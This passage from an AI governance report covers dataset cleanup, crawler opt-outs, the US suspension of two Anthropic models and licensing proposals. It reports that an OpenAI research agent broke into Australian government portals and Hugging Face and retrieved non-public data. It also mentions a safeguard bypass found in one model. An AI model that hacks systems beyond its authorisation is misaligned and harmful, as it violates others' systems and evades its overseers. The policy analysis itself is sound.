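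Fewer than one in a million entries in LAION-5B linked to suspected illegal material, but anyone who had downloaded all the images probably had some of it on their servers. LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada and from Stanford.

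People who held the old list could delete the entries missing from the new one. LAION could not make them do this and didn't know who most of them were.

Thiel also recommended that distributors stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The American company Runway, which had released version 1.5, deleted it from its Hugging Face page in August 2024 and called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. By then users had copied the weights elsewhere and built many variants of them, including a large share of the models on Civitai.

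### What a prohibition can undo

Possessing these images was already a crime in Germany and nearly everywhere else. The prohibition didn't keep links to them out of LAION-5B, because the volunteers processed billions of addresses automatically and nobody had checked them against the lists of known images. It did give everyone a strong reason to act once Thiel had found them. A more useful law might require compilers to run that check before they publish, though the check would still miss images that aren't yet on the lists.

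After a dataset is published, a court can order a hub to remove it and order the companies the court can identify to delete their copies. The court has much less power over what a model has already learned, because no part of the weights file corresponds to a single image. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" material, but the only sure way to remove an image's influence is to retrain the model without it.

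A regulator can instead order a company to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. The remedy worked because Everalbum, unlike Runway, had not released its models.

Copyright cases can also end with the data deleted and the models intact. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but it did not have to withdraw any model. Deleting the data can be difficult too. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archives still contained articles that the organisation had told publishers it was removing. Common Crawl's director said that the file format did not allow deletions.

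### Missing and wrong licences

A dataset's licence determines whether others may use it commercially and whether they must credit its makers. Developers usually find the licence on a label on the dataset's page on a hub such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Mahari and colleagues checked these labels against the terms published by the datasets' creators. Labels were missing for 69% of the 1,858 datasets on Hugging Face and 72% on GitHub. After the team searched the papers and original pages, the share without a known licence fell to 30%.

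The most quoted result is that 66% of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed were in the wrong category of use. By the paper's counts, about three quarters of these mismatches were missing labels, which might make a careful developer avoid a dataset it could have used. Wrong labels are riskier, and of 352 datasets that the team classed as non-commercial, Hugging Face marked 113 as free for commercial use. The team thinks this usually happens because uploaders copy the licence of the accompanying software. It also counted OpenAI's ban on using its models' answers to build competitors as a non-commercial licence, but lawyers dispute whether the ban applies to people who did not generate the answers themselves.

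The figures come from popular fine-tuning datasets in 2023, so they may not apply to everything on the hubs today. But they show that the label, which a volunteer may have filled in carelessly, often affects developers more than the author's terms do.

### Websites that refuse

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to avoid particular pages. The file is only a request, and whoever runs the crawler decides whether to obey it.

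*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, measured how these requests changed, using archived copies from 2016 to April 2024 of 14,000 web domains behind three large text datasets derived from Common Crawl. Domains that completely refused at least one major AI or archive crawler supplied about 1% of the text in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. News sites accounted for much of the increase.

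Website owners often refused some companies but forgot others. In the largest sources of one dataset, refusals of OpenAI covered 26% of the text, while refusals of Meta covered only 4%. Some sites named crawlers that Anthropic said it did not operate but left out its real one. Many sites also had terms of service that forbade crawling but no robots.txt file that a crawler could read.

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites. Of these, 10.6% completely barred GPTBot and 9.5% completely barred Common Crawl's crawler. Among the 3,668 news outlets they examined, 55% of those rated high for factual accuracy refused GPTBot, compared with under 4% of those rated low. They also found that the share of collected text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025, but the educational quality of the text as a whole did not fall.

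Ordinary websites opt out of AI training much less often. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl's lists, which rarely include sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 4.3% of the sites that responded opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list. The three studies sampled different parts of the web, so their percentages do not form a trend.

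### The European opt-out

European law gives some of these requests legal force. Under a 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy lawfully accessible content for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Reservations for online content must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine content even when its use is reserved. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to identify and respect these reservations.

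The wording of a website's ban on copying can affect whether a court enforces it. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his photos while checking captions, although his photo agency's website prohibited automated copying. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION, partly because Kneschke had not shown that machines could understand a ban written in ordinary language when LAION made the copy in 2021.

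The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. A newspaper can use the summary to find out that a developer took its articles, which would otherwise be almost impossible. The owner of a small blog probably won't find it on the list. Developers publish the summary after training, so an owner can use it to support a complaint but not to keep the text out of the model.

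### Cloudflare's block

Cloudflare is an American company that protects websites and speeds them up. Visitors' requests pass through its servers before reaching a customer's site, so it can block a crawler that ignores robots.txt. It says it handles traffic for 20% of the web.

AI companies crawl websites heavily but send them few visitors. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 in which Google crawled about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a website, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. In July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, and said that more than a million customers had already chosen the one-click block it had offered since September 2024. In practice, it began asking the owner of each new domain whether to allow AI crawlers. Previously, AI crawlers had access unless the owner blocked them, as CJR's *Cloudflare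 Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) explains.

A stricter default took effect on 15 September 2026. Cloudflare (2026) had announced that new domains would, by default, block crawlers that collect training data from pages with advertisements. According to Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, the same rule applied to existing free-plan customers who had not chosen a setting.

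Cloudflare planned to block Googlebot on sites that refused training, because it classed Googlebot as a crawler for both search and training. According to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare had dropped this plan by 27 September. A site's refusal now becomes a line in its robots.txt file, which Microsoft plans for Bing to obey from early 2027. Cloudflare's customers depended on Google more than Google depended on any one of them, because a site that blocks Googlebot risks disappearing from Google's search results.

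Some crawlers also get around the block. *terms.txt* (2026) describes Cloudflare's August 2025 finding that Perplexity, an AI search company, had used undeclared identities and changed networks to fetch pages from sites that refused its crawler. Perplexity disputed this. Network companies can block people by mistake. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with automated browsers like those researchers use and found that between 7% and 15% of visits were blocked, depending on the browser's settings. It also found that a site's network provider mattered more than its popularity.

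### Which has changed crawling more?

The first large wave of refusals came after August 2023, when OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, and promised that it would obey robots.txt. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) dates the start of publishers' blocking to the same summer and finds that about 75% of its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. The EU opt-out and Cloudflare's default had little to do with this wave. EU countries had to put the opt-out into national law by June 2021, but refusals stayed rare for another two years.

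Since then, suppliers' default settings seem to have mattered more than the legal right to opt out, which every website owner had. The e-commerce company Shoptet, whose shops are mainly Czech and Slovak, added an opt-out to its template in the late summer of 2026. In October, Lawenda found it on about 60% of Shoptet's shops, and the template produced 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Where owners had to switch on a similar setting themselves, at most 2.1% had done so.

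Cloudflare's blocks probably affect more crawling than the EU's rules do. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training in September 2026. If Cloudflare serves a fifth of all sites, that would be about 3% of the web. The blocks work even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, as long as Cloudflare recognises them. This evidence is indirect because the figure covers only Cloudflare's customers and measures sites rather than text or requests. Lawenda's method can't detect network blocks. Tests in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt, so for them a robots.txt request may work almost as well as a block.

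Neither has stopped crawling from growing. GPTBot's requests rose by 147% in the year to July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web*. A new refusal also leaves old copies in existing datasets unless the people training a model choose to honour it. The Apertus team did so for version 1.0, applying recent refusals to text collected years earlier.

Cloudflare can add a line to a customer's robots.txt that disallows AI training, and in the EU that line may count as a legal reservation of rights. Lawenda notes that courts have not settled whether a supplier's default expresses the rights holder's own decision. If it does, an American company's default setting can determine which European texts developers may legally use.

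Newspapers in D could turn on Cloudflare's block today without a new law. D's government could not have made Cloudflare keep the rule against Googlebot. It would also struggle to find out which models had already been trained on the newspapers' archives.

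## States with and without frontier developers

Country D hosts none of the companies whose decisions affect it, while the United States hosts most of them. In June 2026, the US government used that position to take two of the most capable models offline worldwide.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that protect software against attackers. The US government and Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

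Within days the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, had found a way around some of those safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, considered the flaw serious and said that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, in which the flaw was narrow and exposed only a few minor software weaknesses that were already known.

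On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, that immediately required it to get a licence before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

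The letter left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models kept running.

Access to the models was restored in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff work with the model again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

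In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick could bring the requirement back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also built a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments, including earlier government access to its most advanced models and a share of its compute for government testing.

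President Trump had signed the order making this kind of early testing voluntary ten days before the letter. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to, without any letter. A government that has carried out a threat once can expect more compliance with later requests, although outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic's experience influenced OpenAI. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

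### Why the order worked, and where it would have failed

A home state, where a developer is based, can therefore stop a closed model worldwide within hours. The United States could do this because Fable 5 existed only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran, and because the company's managers, offices and money were within reach of American courts. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to settle. The type of letter also helped because, according to Kessler, it needed no approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications.

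The government told Anthropic to stop, but Anthropic's own engineers switched the models off. The company could have kept them running while it asked a court to suspend the order, and it would have had a respectable case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

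Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The government's best reply is probably that a rival can learn a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). So no court has decided the question, and the government got what it wanted without having to prove it had the power.

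If Anthropic had defied the letter, officials could have prosecuted its executives or turned to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds also offered Fable 5. Officials would probably have succeeded, but it would have taken much longer than one evening.

The US government could not have recalled published weights. If Anthropic had put the Fable 5 weights on Hugging Face on 9 June, people everywhere would have had three days to copy them, and a letter to the company would not have removed those copies. The law would also have been harder to use, because American export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

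A home state has no such hold over other countries' developers, either. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, found the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is in China and outside Lutnick's reach. Anthropic ran this test itself and published it in its own defence. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with the same capability remained in unrestricted use (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

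The order also harmed the United States. American companies lost access to the models along with everyone else, and two days after Lutnick imposed the restrictions, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked him to lift them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Rozenshtein thinks a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. He also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and it might have been slower to accept this harm in order to stop a company it liked.

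Users in D also lost access to Fable 5, and their government had no part in the decision. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access on the same night. A clinic in D that had built its software on Fable 5 would still have gone offline.

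### What China can require of its developers

The Chinese government has general rules for some of what Lutnick did by private letter. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, also examines large models before companies can launch them. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

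If Chinese officials ask, a company must tell them where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works. If the service produces illegal content, which includes calls to subvert state power, the company must stop generating it, improve the model through further training and report the incident. In the terms used for D's regulator, the Chinese government can permit, see and stop.

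These duties mostly do not apply to companies that only publish weights, but the main Chinese developers also run public services in China, and training one model that satisfies the regulator is cheaper than training two. People who downloaded DeepSeek's R1 in other countries therefore got a model that tended to avoid subjects that China censors. Perplexity later trained this tendency out of its own version. A home state can thus influence weights before their release, though others can undo some of that influence afterwards.

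China can also restrict technology exports. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, then needed the government's approval to sell the app together with its algorithm.

The Chinese government rarely publishes its orders to individual developers, so it is harder to establish how often it gives them. Lutnick's letter also became public only because journalists obtained a copy, but Anthropic could announce its objections the same evening, and a customer could sue. A Chinese developer that disagrees with its government is much less free to object publicly or sue.

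### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most states host no frontier developer such as Anthropic or Moonshot. Some of them still have large markets or write rules that their neighbours copy, and these are called AI middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026), a working paper from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, covers what twenty of them had done by 30 July 2026.

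The study counts a state as hosting a frontier developer if a developer there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold taken from Californian law. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general models, but outside estimates put them below that threshold, so the sample of states without frontier developers includes France and Canada. It also includes Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the EU, for a total of twenty. The researchers chose the sample for regional spread and for languages they could read, so it does not represent all states without frontier developers.

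Five researchers searched laws, draft laws, regulators' guidance and national strategies for provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Their software used AI models to help extract the text. They sorted the provisions under four headings: assessing risks to a whole sector or society; testing models or checking claims about them; prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search under a heading found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

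Sixteen of the twenty had provisions under at least three headings, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The binding duties that exist fall on deployers, platforms, buyers and firms that a regulator already supervises. Many governments have set up bodies to test models, but almost none can act on what they find.

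The 22 percent figure counts a minor clause the same as a major one, and it includes strategies and guidance, which could not have been binding in the first place. It excludes defence and national security, as well as general laws that don't single out this kind of AI. Italy's order against DeepSeek rested on a general data protection law, so these states have more binding law to use against AI companies than the figure suggests. The finding on evaluation duties is more reliable, because a single law imposing such a duty in any of the nineteen other jurisdictions would have refuted it.

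Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, would probably not be surprised by these results. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered because the EU has repeatedly delayed it and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically risky. In his view, international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI as a strategic necessity. He also argues that foreign rules for technology companies used to work partly because few politicians paid attention to them, and that more politicians now do. He concludes that middle powers should govern how people use AI on their territory and give up on constraining the developers.

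Schwab and colleagues reply that rules for deployers cannot replace rules for developers. A model acquires its abilities in training, every product built on it inherits them, and no single product shows them all. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, but the images can appear in any country the model reaches. Schwab and colleagues accept that a middle power acting alone cannot write a treaty that constrains the leading companies, but argue that these states could close gaps in their own law now, before governments agree on which capabilities to prohibit, and build the practical arrangements that any later treaty would need. They also say that nobody had recorded what duties these states had created, so the published evidence could not yet settle whether Leicht was right.

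The reply explains why governing deployment is not enough, but it does not show that middle powers can do more. D's regulator may know that the fault is in the weights and still have no way to make the developer correct it. The mapping records written rules but does not show whether any developer has changed a model because of them. Leicht seems right about burdensome demands from one middle power acting alone. His case is weaker for demands that a developer can easily meet, such as telling a government about an incident.

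The two sides also disagree about what developers do when one large market sets stricter rules. Christoph (2026), whom Schwab and colleagues cite, expects developers to keep the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe at little cost. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the European standard would spread, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and a separate model for each market would cost too much. If Iradukunda is right, Kenya or Chile may get safer models without having any leverage. But they would have no say in what the standard required, and they would lose the benefit if Europe relaxed it.

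### Australia hears from OpenAI

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own over many steps. This one was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get into non-public data at another health agency, it tried Medicare, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

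The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs that it started after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

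On 6 October a parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Anthropic's witness said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such cases in Australia. The committee had little ability to verify either company's account.

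Nobody disputed Australia's authority over the breach, since the computers were its own, and the government is considering whether OpenAI broke the law. The government had trouble finding out about the breach, partly because of ordinary poor security. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated", and better monitoring might have caught it. The nine-day delay was also the government's own.

The inquiry and the publicity did get results. OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations at once, even with incomplete information, and it told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. It also said it would support compulsory reporting, which the government is considering alongside an AI safety law for 2027. A company that wants Australian customers can easily make these concessions. A demand to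 let Australian officials inspect its training runs would be a better test of the country's leverage.

A reporting law would need careful drafting to cover the next such case. Schwab and colleagues follow the OECD in defining a serious incident by harms such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Copying some non-sensitive statistics might not qualify, and they find that the laws in their sample do not require anyone to report near misses. Companies can also report only the incidents they know about. OpenAI found the Medicare breach eight weeks after it happened because it was searching for incidents. In the week before the hearing, it said that this review was costing over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips. A law that required companies to report incidents but not to search for them would give them an incentive not to search.

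The US government also learned of the flaw in Fable 5 from a company, although Kessler insists that it then made its own assessment. The government could act within hours because Anthropic was American, while Australia could only invite OpenAI to a hearing.

### What national programmes buy

Two days after the Fable order, Kohli (2026) wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that the order was the worst fear of people who watch technology policy. "Sovereign AI" usually means that a country has its own data centres, its own models or both.

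Data centres are the easier part to buy. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, cost Britain £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the type the Apertus team used. In 2024 India approved a five-year programme worth about $1.25 billion, much of it to rent chips cheaply to researchers and start-ups. These are large sums for public research, but Microsoft's planned investment in Britain is more than twenty times the Indian programme's budget.

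The Apertus figures allow a rough estimate of what a frontier model would cost. At the average speed of the team's chips in the longest stage of training, all 10,752 chips in the main section of Alps would take about 14 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, and Switzerland's other scientists could not use the machine during that time. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the 108 million chip-hours would cost about $270 million for a single successful run, before staff, data and failed experiments. The resulting model would only just reach the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use, and it would soon need a successor.

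South Korea has tried a cheaper version. In 2025 it committed about $390 million to support five teams aiming to reach 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models, and planned to drop the weaker teams along the way. In January 2026 it eliminated the team from Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model used a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The decision shows how hard it is to define a national model when nearly everyone builds on published work.

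If D's clinics could switch to a national model overnight, D's threat to block a foreign service would be more believable. But the national model would not make D's demands cheaper for the foreign company to meet. It may even weaken D's leverage, because customers who have already switched no longer bring the company income that D could threaten to cut off.

National models are better understood as insurance, and the Fable case suggests that they are worth less than Kohli implies. People who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could use Anthropic's other models the same night, or go to OpenAI. A national model well behind all of these would have helped them little. It would matter much more if the United States cut a country off from every American model, as it cut Iran off from SWIFT. A government should base its spending on national models on how it views that risk.

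For most states, running an open-weight model on domestic machines would provide most of this insurance at far lower cost, because someone else has paid for the training. Its users would be several months behind the best closed models and would depend on foreign developers, mostly Chinese ones, continuing to publish. A small public team that can test and retrain these models would help, and could also tell a regulator what a foreign model does. Australia's AI Safety Institute could do such work, but it could not have found the Medicare breach through testing, because OpenAI had never released the model.

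Neither route ends the dependence on chips, because the machines in Lugano, Bristol and most other public centres use Nvidia processors, which American export controls can cover. A state that supplies something the frontier developers cannot replace has a stronger position than one with its own model. Taiwan is the extreme case in the Arcadia Impact sample, since TSMC makes most of the advanced chips on which the leading models run. Taiwan could halt frontier training almost everywhere within months. But doing so would destroy its most important industry and antagonise the United States, on which it relies for defence, so it is very unlikely to use that power to change how OpenAI trains its models.

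## Licensing

Lutnick's export licence requirement for Fable 5 came three days after the model's release. Many people who worry about powerful models would rather require developers to get a government licence before release. The state can refuse such a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Developers also use the word "licence" for the terms they attach to published weights. A use licence is a private grant that tells people what they may do with a model they have downloaded. The developer grants it to everyone at once, usually without knowing who they are. If a company breaks the terms, no official has to act, and the developer must decide whether a lawsuit is worth the money.

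### How a government licence would work

The best-known proposal is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They pointed out that airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already need official permission to operate. They suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy the most dangerous AI models widely, and possibly one to develop them, but thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023. Earlier that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable models.

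A licensing regime needs a rule that determines who must apply. Compute is a convenient basis for this rule because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the larger Apertus model would be exempt, since its training took about 8% of that. But compute is a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. Testing what a model can do is more accurate, but it can't be done before the model is trained.

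The developer would then apply, giving the regulator access to the model, its own test results and an account of how it protects the weights from theft. The regulator's staff, or a laboratory they trust, would try to make the model do dangerous things, such as breaking into a simulated company network. They would also need to test it with the safeguards removed, since a thief might remove them.

The regulator could refuse the licence or grant it with conditions, such as requiring the developer to serve only vetted customers for the first three months and to report serious misuse. It would also need a rule on when a changed model requires a new application, since developers keep training their models after release and each round of training can change how a model behaves.

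If new evidence of danger appeared, the regulator could withdraw the licence. The developer of a closed model would then have to switch the model off, but withdrawal would achieve little if the weights were already public.

### The American substitute

The United States has no such law. Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and that Trump postponed it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks objected.

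Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines, but the final order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order still creates the benchmark a compulsory scheme would need.

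Critics say the administration has introduced licensing anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites the treatment of Anthropic and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank further to the right, had already described the June order in *What Should Be Done* (2026) as an involuntary approval system in practice.

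This is a fair description for the few companies that the programme covers. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives have said it would be risky to skip the review. But no law penalises a company for releasing a model without the review, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme that had no statutory basis. The arrangement therefore works only while companies would rather wait than sue, and that could change if the government held back a very profitable model for months.

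*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them by mid-October. A developer that fails a test under secret rules would struggle to show that the government had treated it unfairly.

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord grants no permission, though it allows that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

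On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would have the team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC could more easily prove that a company had hired no auditor than that its controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses.

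### Bills and state laws

Of the bills before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to creating a true licence. It would permanently ban systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks or could escape human control. Developers of other advanced models would need authorisation from a new federal department, which would inspect each model before release and could later order the developer to disable it. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it.

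Senate negotiators have drafted a milder bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

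Under a licensing system, officials must approve a model before its release, whereas Anthropic's draft would allow the release unless a judge blocked it. If the draft had been law in June, Lutnick could not have acted by letter, and the flaw in Fable 5, at least as Anthropic describes it, would probably not have met the draft's test. That is a reason to read the draft as Anthropic's response to the order as well as a safety proposal.

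Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, member-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The authority writes rules for brokers under the supervision of a government agency, inspects them and can expel them. Expulsion ends a broker's business because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to be members. An AI body on this model could act as a licensor only if Congress made membership compulsory, because an expelled developer could otherwise go on releasing models.

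Some US states require AI developers to disclose information but not to get approval before releasing a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds registration with the state. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits. An auditor can find that a company has ignored its own safety plan, but developers don't need an auditor's approval to release a model. A certificate that only reassures customers is a form of disclosure, but if the law forbids release without one, whoever issues it is granting a licence.

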